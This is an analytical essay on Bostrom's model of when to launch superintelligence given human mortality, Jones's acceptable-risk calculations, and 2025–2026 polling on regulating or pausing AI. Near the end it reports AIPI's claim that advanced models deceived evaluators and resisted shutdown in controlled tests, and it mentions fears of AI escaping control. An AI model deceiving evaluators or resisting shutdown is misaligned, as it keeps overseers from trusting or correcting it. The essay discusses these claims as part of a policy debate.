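These limits are averages. An American aged 30 has about 50 years left and one aged 80 has about nine. If superintelligence added 20 years to each life, the 30-year-old should accept a risk of up to 29% and the 80-year-old up to 69%. If it gave each of them 1,400 years, the limits would be 96% and 99%. In a choice between now and never, age therefore matters most when the expected gain is modest.

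Bostrom then lets developers choose when to launch. The risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), a person's expected remaining years are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance of surviving it and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest at:

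t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, the best time is now. The table gives some of his results.

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% of what remains | Now | Now | Now | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

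(The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years instead of 31, an error that a reader found by recalculating the table.)

Fast safety work makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow work makes it pointless, so the longest waits come in between.

Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. It grows to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to zero. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 1.1 years. With all three adjustments and an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is 8.4 years, and launching then would still carry a 21% chance of killing everyone.

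Bostrom also considers the more realistic case in which nobody can build AGI yet. He assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the real system to study. It then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve months, and slows down after that. With AGI five years away, an initial risk of 20%, and safety work that removes 5% of that risk a year until AGI arrives, the best pause after reaching AGI is about nine months. If developers could also speed up AGI's development, they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds imperfect safety tests, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

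Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life, but real death rates start low and climb with age. Bostrom puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the people alive, so the model more than triples the real number. With the real rate in his formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. The exact answer would be somewhat lower, because people now alive would age during the wait. A 2.5% annual chance of dying is typical of Americans in their early seventies, so his waiting times suit them much better than they suit the typical person alive today, who is just over 30.

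### Longer lives and acceptable risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones also found that longer lives can justify much larger risks. He calculated the largest one-off risk of extinction that a society should accept if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. He then repeated the calculation for AI that also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

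| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and halved death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Quickly (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Very quickly (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, higher consumption can improve a year of life only up to a limit, so even infinite consumption would justify an existential risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%, respectively. The benefit of extra years of life is not limited in this way. As Jones puts it, lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, because both change a person's chance of being alive.

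A ratio explains most of the effect of lower mortality. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so a life with a 1% annual death rate is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years in present terms. Halving the death rate raises this to 67 years. Risking 50 years to get 67 is worthwhile if the chance of losing is below 25%.

Jones gives everybody the same death rate, but the acceptable risk can also be calculated by age. An American can expect to live another 50 years at age 30 and another nine at 80. Assuming constant death rates that match those figures, halving the death rate would justify a risk of 33% at 30 and 46% at 80. The gap is modest because half of a high death rate is still high. Old age strengthens the case for speed much more if AI makes old people young again than if it only improves their medical care.

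### Whether the cure and the safety would arrive

Superintelligence might not extend life quickly enough to help the old. If treatments took ten years to reach patients, fewer than half of today's 80-year-olds would live to receive them, but an immediate launch would put all of them at risk. Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom had not estimated how likely this was. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay. In one of his scenarios, with AGI already available and a 50% initial risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary death rates fall at once to the level he expects from superintelligence.

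The case for speed also depends on old people wanting the extra years. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that they valued their remaining time, but it doesn't show that they wanted centuries more, or more time than younger people wanted.

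Some people think a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. If they are right, launching superintelligence early would offer an 80-year-old little benefit while putting a young person's full life at risk. Bostrom answers that people who hold this view are probably thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, and that superintelligence might remove both.

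Waiting may not make the launch safer either. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Less careful developers or military projects might continue in secret. Computing power might accumulate and make progress more sudden once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might leave people unwilling to accept a later, more useful one. If a pause leaves the risk unchanged or makes it worse, d is zero or negative, and the rule gives a 30-year-old no more reason to wait than an 80-year-old. Two people of the same age can therefore disagree about a particular pause because one thinks governments would enforce it badly.

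### Grandchildren and future generations

Few people care only about their own survival. If launching superintelligence now carries a 20% existential risk, and waiting would cut that risk by one percentage point, then launching now raises an 80-year-old's chance of survival by about three percentage points and lowers each grandchild's by about one. An 80-year-old who values each of four grandchildren's lives as much as their own should therefore prefer to wait.

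The same concern can make young people less patient. A 30-year-old who cares as much about an 80-year-old grandmother as about themselves should favour launching now, because she would gain three points and the 30-year-old would lose only one. Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out across the population. They also weaken the link between age and opinion, because relatives who all give equal weight to every family member should reach the same answer, whatever their ages.

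Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while most would still benefit from a launch delayed by a few decades. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the rule still works if m becomes the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. If that chance is 0.1%, an 80-year-old with this aim should be as patient as a selfish 30-year-old. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of a launch against such background risks. He found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

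Even a small concern for the future makes a large difference in Bostrom's model. A reader in the online discussion supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, this moves the launch from eight months to 11 years away. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

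Jones gets a less cautious result when AI also extends lives. With γ at 2 and AI that brings infinite consumption, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length. If AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. This result assumes that the only choice is between using AI now and never using it. If developers could wait until it was safer, nearly all of those generations would still get the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that delay may be better, and Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing. The original code had missed the best answers, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some pauses were worthwhile.

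### Imposing the risk on others

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. But a patient can refuse surgery, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who would rather wait. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the online discussion that the analysis effectively lets a social planner decide for the patient, and that it leaves out things people want besides a long and pleasant life, such as the world's survival. Bostrom replied that he was analysing the consequences of a decision, not who should make it, and that a preference for the world's survival belonged in a separate analysis.

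Adding up everyone's chances of survival does not necessarily favour the old. In the example with a 20% risk, an 80-year-old gains three percentage points from an immediate launch, which outweighs the combined losses of three 30-year-olds but not of four, and the world has many more young adults than people in their eighties. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the badly off would favour speed, since the old and the sick have the least time left. Someone who thinks the young have a stronger claim because they have had fewer years would weigh these interests differently.

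Many people also think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If a death caused by a launch counts three times as much as one from natural causes, waiting is better in this example even for the 80-year-olds. Someone who thinks putting others in mortal danger without their consent is wrong would reject the launch no matter how much old people stood to gain.

Jones notes that his model leaves out another moral difference, between the certain death of 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies. An individual faces the same risk in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse because it would also destroy whatever people hoped would outlast them.

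Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a broader objection in the online discussion. He argued that earlier generations would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality if they had followed the same reasoning. Bostrom answered that governments also spend far more on living people than on distant generations, and that philosophers often work out the consequences of a view without endorsing it. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's argument is stronger on policy, because the model gives no weight to what happens after everyone now alive has died. Bostrom does say that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

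Other readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to enslave everyone else. Bostrom's model counts a failed launch as the loss of all future years, so it leaves out years that people would rather not live. Such outcomes would make a failed launch worse for people of every age, and would strengthen the case for waiting if safety work made them less likely.

### What the argument predicts

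If the argument is right, support for delay should fall with age among people who care mainly about their own survival, expect superintelligence to cure ageing and agree about the risk. The fall should be slight before 50 and much steeper after 70, because adult death rates double roughly every eight years. A pollster who groups all over-65s together would combine people whose yearly chance of dying is about 1.5% with people whose chance is 15%. Poor health should also reduce support for delay at any age. Among people who don't expect AI to extend life, neither age nor health should have this effect.

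Bostrom says that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, because age groups may disagree about the risk, people may care about their families, and some may misunderstand what would benefit them. Older people supported a pause more than younger people did in the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, perhaps because they do not expect a cure for ageing. Lower support among older people would not prove that they hope to live longer, since they might instead think the danger is exaggerated.

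One critic cites his own lifespan as a reason for caution. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He calls Bostrom's support for speed "abhorrent". His position is consistent with the selfish rule, because a man his age has less than a 1% chance of dying in a given year and would gain from waiting if a year of safety work cut the risk from AI by even one percentage point.

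An experiment could test whether people reason this way. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample that superintelligence might cure ageing within a few years of its launch, and then ask everyone how long developers should wait. If the hope of living longer influences the answers, the information should reduce support for delay more among 80-year-olds than among 30-year-olds.

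## From expectations to support for regulating, slowing or stopping AI

Most pollsters who ask what people want done about AI ask about the technology in general, without mentioning superintelligence or a cure for ageing. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Their results show how support for regulation varies with age, perceived risk and trust, but less about who would want superintelligence to arrive sooner and who would want it later.

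### Who thinks AI needs regulation

Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.3, and national averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated how the rating varied with people's characteristics. Each row of the table compares people who are alike in country, education, income, politics and the other traits in the model.

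| Group | Compared with | Difference in agreement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as more of a risk | Sees it as more of an opportunity | +0.63 | 0.07 |
| Sees AI as neither | Sees it as more of an opportunity | −0.21 | 0.07 |
| High trust in technology firms | Low trust | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Aged 35–49 | Aged 18–34 | +0.18 | 0.08 |
| Aged 50–64 | Aged 18–34 | +0.45 | 0.07 |
| Aged 65 and over | Aged 18–34 | +0.60 | 0.08 |

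Being 65 or over made almost as much difference to support for regulation as seeing AI as a risk. The model adjusts for perceived risk, so seeing AI as more dangerous doesn't fully explain older people's support, at least on this rough measure. The question was whether AI is an opportunity or a risk "to human society", and someone who worries about deepfakes could give the same answer as someone who worries about extinction.

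Perceived risk is also a weak predictor of support for regulation. The simple correlation was 0.11, so perceived risk accounts for about 1% of the variation. One reason is that people who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity were the least supportive, perhaps because some of them chose the middle of every scale.

The published table marks the estimate for trust in technology firms as statistically significant. But the estimate is only 1.66 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of 1.96, and Lundgren and Tallberg correctly call it insignificant in their text. In a second model, which counted only whether people agreed at all, trust had a significant effect, and people who trusted firms were again more supportive. There is no sign in these results that distrust of AI companies drives the demand for regulation.

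The positive figures for people over 50 concern only agreement that AI requires regulation, not views on how fast it should be developed. The survey also shows that people can want regulation without putting safety first. Each respondent also chose between nine pairs of imaginary regulations, which varied randomly in whether they aimed to protect people from AI or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but a safety aim made them only 1.3 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, compared with 22 points in the United Kingdom.

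People with more education or higher incomes agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation. But a safety aim increased a proposal's appeal by 8.5 points less among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Older people might likewise want more regulation while caring less about safety than younger people do, but Lundgren and Tallberg do not compare the effect of a safety aim across age groups.

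The study doesn't test the prediction that old people who hope for a cure for ageing would favour faster AI development, because a pensioner could hope for such a cure and still want laws against AI fraud.

Across all seven countries, people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, about four times the effect of having governments write the rules or applying them internationally. People would choose an international regulation written by governments and aimed at safety an estimated 59% of the time, compared with 41% for a national one written by firms to promote innovation. In China and India, the preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance.

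Respondents who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, leaned more towards safety. This links fear to policy views, but doesn't prove that the fear came first. Someone who dislikes technology companies, for example, might become both more fearful and more supportive of safety rules.

### Fear of extinction and support for a pause

Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, asking about both extinction and AI policy. According to The Blaze, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% in total saw at least a moderate risk. On a separate question, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI, 31% favoured continuing and 22% didn't know.

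These totals do not show whether the people who fear extinction also want a pause. The share of Americans who gave both answers could be anywhere from 11% to 48%. At least 15% must have seen a moderate or greater risk without choosing a pause. To measure the connection, Politico would have to publish support for a pause at each level of perceived risk.

The results by 2024 presidential vote suggest that the connection is loose:

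| | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain destruction | 17% | 17% |
| At least a moderate risk | 61% | 72% |
| Pause development | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 40% | 28% |

Trump voters were almost evenly divided over a pause, although most saw at least a moderate risk. Harris voters preferred a pause by two to one. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, adds that nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if that meant taking risks.

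Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries: the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain and Canada. Irtafax reports that support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, and the share who saw at least a moderate risk from 55% to 65%. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany.

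Press accounts have sometimes confused support for a pause with seeing a risk, or exaggerated the results. Digi24, a Romanian outlet, opens by reporting a majority in favour of a pause, but even the highest national figure barely passes half, and the majorities are of people who see a risk. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, says that a third of Americans chose "moderate" risk. Added to the other two answers, that would make the total about 70% instead of 63%.

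In the United States, 17% of people thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The average across the six countries was 12%, which implies about 11% in the other five. Yet Americans were no more supportive of a pause than the British were. Some people who think destruction is nearly certain may also think a pause would be useless.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, argues that people have come to fear AI before gaining much experience of it. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports his point that a third of respondents had never used AI software or had used it only very rarely. That could explain some of the vaguer unease. But people learn little from using a chatbot about whether a future system would escape control, and young Americans, many of whom use chatbots heavily, have become more worried about AI in recent years.

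The timing of the poll may matter more. Public First began interviewing the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, while warnings from his company's staff were being widely reported. The poll recorded opinion at a moment of alarm, and repeating it in a quieter month would help show how much of that opinion lasts.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Politico's question asked people to choose whether developers should pause to reduce the risks because AI is already good enough, or continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. It had no option for slower development, so anyone who wanted AI to improve gradually had to pick the closer option or say "don't know". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published three days after Public First finished interviewing, reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and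 that most worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

Several other pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed:

- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks. The other two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China.
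- Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) comes from a progressive advocacy group. It found that 54% of adults wanted more government oversight even if AI progressed more slowly, 23% wanted faster progress even with less oversight, and 23% were unsure.
- FGS Global's *Radar Pulse*, by a communications consultancy, reports that 63% of the public put AI safety ahead of the global AI race, and that the preference was as firm in the United States as in Canada, Europe and Japan.

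The cautious option was always more popular, but its lead was smaller when it had an obvious drawback. Almost everyone in the Fox poll wanted "careful" development, which sounds as if it has no drawbacks. In the Demand Progress poll, 76% said that companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, when the question mentioned no drawback. Support for oversight was 22 points lower when the same people had to accept slower progress. The two questions differ in other ways, but the drop suggests that high figures for safety rules, such as the 86% who backed independent standards in Quinnipiac University's September poll, overstate how many people would give something up for them.

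The Future of Life Institute commissioned the firm Bryson Gillette to poll 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

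That 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence after a convincing safety test, and the two groups could disagree once a company claimed to have passed one. The wording also resembles the Institute's own position. Later in October 2025, it launched a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. The Institute therefore had reason to choose favourable questions, though polls by other organisations point in the same direction. Its pollsters also asked about timelines, so they could check whether people who expect advanced AI soon are more or less likely to want it banned.

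Answers to these policy questions differ less by age than by party. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Coordination was the choice of 54% of over-65s and 49% of under-30s, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of that size. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it.

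Older people nevertheless lean towards caution in the surveys that show a clear age difference. They were more likely to want regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, more supportive of a pause in the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, and more likely to tell YouGov in May 2026 that AI was developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that nearly two thirds of American adults held the same view in October. None of these surveys separates older people who hope AI will extend their lives from those who don't expect it to, so the results could conceal a minority who favour rapid development.

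### Whether arguments change opinion

It takes an experiment to learn what happens when people are made more afraid of AI, because polls can only show that fear and caution are correlated. Critics of the focus on extinction often predict that it will distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 PNAS paper, with three online experiments totaling 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits.

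Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants worried far more about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines were randomly assigned, so they must have caused the difference in existential concern.

The results count strongly against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry about AI. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants saw only a few headlines and answered straight away. They also don't cover journalists and legislators, whose time is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends its only AI hearing of the year on extinction will not discuss hiring software, even if the public is still worried about both.

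The Harvard University study *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) looked at a longer and more persuasive message by polling the audience at a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

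About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The median jumped because the survey offered seven broad ranges, and enough people near the middle moved up a range that the median did too.

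| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. People who had heard the arguments before may also have already settled their opinions, so we can't tell from this pattern whether experts found the case weak or merely familiar.

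The study had no control group. People who have just listened to a persuasive speaker may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. Those who found the talk unconvincing may have left early or skipped the second survey, and 40 people completed only the first. It would have been better to survey a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half afterwards. Nobody would then have answered the same question twice, though people leaving early would still have been a problem. It would also have helped if the speaker had not been one of the authors.

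The audience was unusual even before the talk. Its median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. After the talk, 96% agreed. For comparison, Kestin and Soares cite 70% agreement among American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The gap between voters and undergraduates fits the idea that older people are more cautious, but Harvard students differ from other Americans in much more than age.

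Hopeful messages also seem to shift opinion. FGS Global says that 37% of its respondents became more positive about AI after reading about its practical benefits. The consultancy advises companies on persuasion, so it has a commercial interest in finding that opinion can shift. Its result and the Harvard one suggest that many people's views on AI still change with the last argument they heard. A follow-up survey could test whether those views last a month or change anyone's support for a pause.

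### Staff, executives and politicians in September 2026

AI companies' employees and executives supplied many of the month's warnings. The Blaze reports that several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. One of them, the researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned before his shares had vested, according to NDTV. This makes him a more credible witness than an executive whose company benefits when people think its products are powerful. But resignations can't show how common his view is, because thousands of employees stayed, for reasons ranging from disagreement with him to a hope of making AI safer from inside.

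In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk voiced support. None of this is the pause that Politico asked respondents about, since all three companies could keep building more capable systems.

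Cumhuriyet reports that about half of Americans thought AI executives sincerely believed AI could destroy humanity, while 26% called their warnings a marketing strategy. Both explanations can be true, since an executive can sincerely fear AI and also notice that strict rules would be harder on smaller competitors.

Politicians' responses only partly followed party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a Washington forum that he headlined with Steve Bannon, a right-wing former adviser to Donald Trump. Sanders complained that the public had had almost no say in how companies developed AI. Another senator, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. This is much less than a ban, because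 development could continue once those conditions were met.

Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. According to Cumhuriyet, he alleged that a sick conspiracy was behind talk of AI escaping control and argued that slowing down would help China. On 19 September he announced plans for an "AI Force". Ten days later he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

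European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sided with the calls for restraint. Digi24 quotes her as saying that if the people developing the technology are clear about the danger, "so should we be". She invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. The EU was also preparing large investments in computing power to catch up with the United States and China, so she could support slowing the development of the most advanced AI while wanting European companies to move faster.

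### Why people with the same forecast want different policies

Believing that advanced AI could arrive soon makes it urgent to decide whether to regulate, slow or stop it, but does not determine which of these someone supports, if any. Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Olle Häggström all take very short timelines seriously. Amodei runs a company that builds advanced AI, Aschenbrenner urged the United States in 2024 to keep its lead over China, and Häggström condemns the case for building AI quickly.

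The disagreement is easier to see if each person weighs a national pause against carrying on. Let k be the chance that rivals would also stop, D the harm a pause would prevent if they did, B the benefits lost through delay, and R the harm if a rival got ahead. If a pause prevents nothing unless rivals join it, it is worthwhile when:

k × D > B + (1 − k) × R

With invented values of 5 for D, 1 for B and 3 for R, the pause is worthwhile if k is above 50%. Someone who puts the probability that China would stop at 70% should therefore support the pause, and someone who puts it at 30% should oppose it, even if they agree on every fact about AI. A person who hopes that AI will soon cure their illness might raise B to 3, and the pause would then be worthwhile only if k is above 75%.

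A country that isn't in the lead may have an R close to zero, because it will probably end up behind another country either way. With R at zero and B at 1, a pause is worthwhile whenever k is above 20%. This may help explain why, as Magyar Nemzet reports, 53% of Canadians and Britons would let their country fall behind if that made AI safer, while nearly half of Trump's voters put staying ahead first. If so, Canadian opinion would also be a poor guide to what Americans would accept.

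An international agreement would raise k, but interest in one was lowest in the two countries that matter most to it, China and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation and that Americans had no clear preference, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom all preferred international rules. Five months later, Fox News also found American voters evenly split.

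Competition between companies creates the same problem on a smaller scale. A supporter of a pause quoted in a second Common Dreams report argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will not slow down while they have to compete for market share, so only the federal government can make them. He thinks even a 5% chance of a bioweapon, an AI-backed dictatorship or a rogue AI wrecking the economy is too high. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power, which would be worse, yet most carried on with their work. They may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that their own work did not affect it.

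The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, describes opponents of new rules as arguing that "premature rules would forfeit those gains and cede strategic ground to China". The gains include expertise for people who could not otherwise afford it and new opportunities for small businesses. Against this, AIPI cites evidence that advanced models have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests. A person could accept both sets of claims and still be undecided, because the dispute is over how much weight each deserves.

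Trust in companies and government affects whether people want AI regulated, slowed or stopped. In its May poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% believed both, so people can distrust AI companies and still expect something good from them. People who also distrust the government have to decide whether it or the companies would be less dangerous in control of superintelligence. A ban that companies obeyed but armies ignored would make that choice worse.

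### How much AI counts in voting

Ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, Politico described its results as an "emerging tech-skeptical realignment of American politics". That may be right, but a large majority in a poll can have little effect on an election if voters care more about other issues. In The Argument's poll of registered voters, which finished in early June, only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

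If these voters split over a pause as Politico's sample did, 48% to 31%, and all of them voted on that issue alone, a candidate who supports a pause would gain about one percentage point against an opponent who rejects one. That could decide a very close race but would make no difference in most districts. The advantage would be larger if the people who care most about AI are also the most worried about it, and the summer's incidents may have raised the 6% figure.

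Voters who want slower development also lack an obvious party to support. The Washington Times (2026) reports a March NBC News poll in which 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks and costs outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the reverse. Voters in the poll trusted neither party to handle the subject. In October, Fortune also reported little confidence in either party, even though eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Sanders and Bannon are on one side of the issue and Trump is on the other, so voting for either party doesn't guarantee a pause or rule one out.

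Data centres may influence votes sooner than superintelligence does. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll in which about 60% of people supported limits on new data centres, with little difference between parties. Residents can see and hear a data centre and blame it for their electricity bills, and local councils can refuse it planning permission. A council that blocks one over its water use also slows the supply of computing power for advanced AI, even if none of its members were thinking about extinction.
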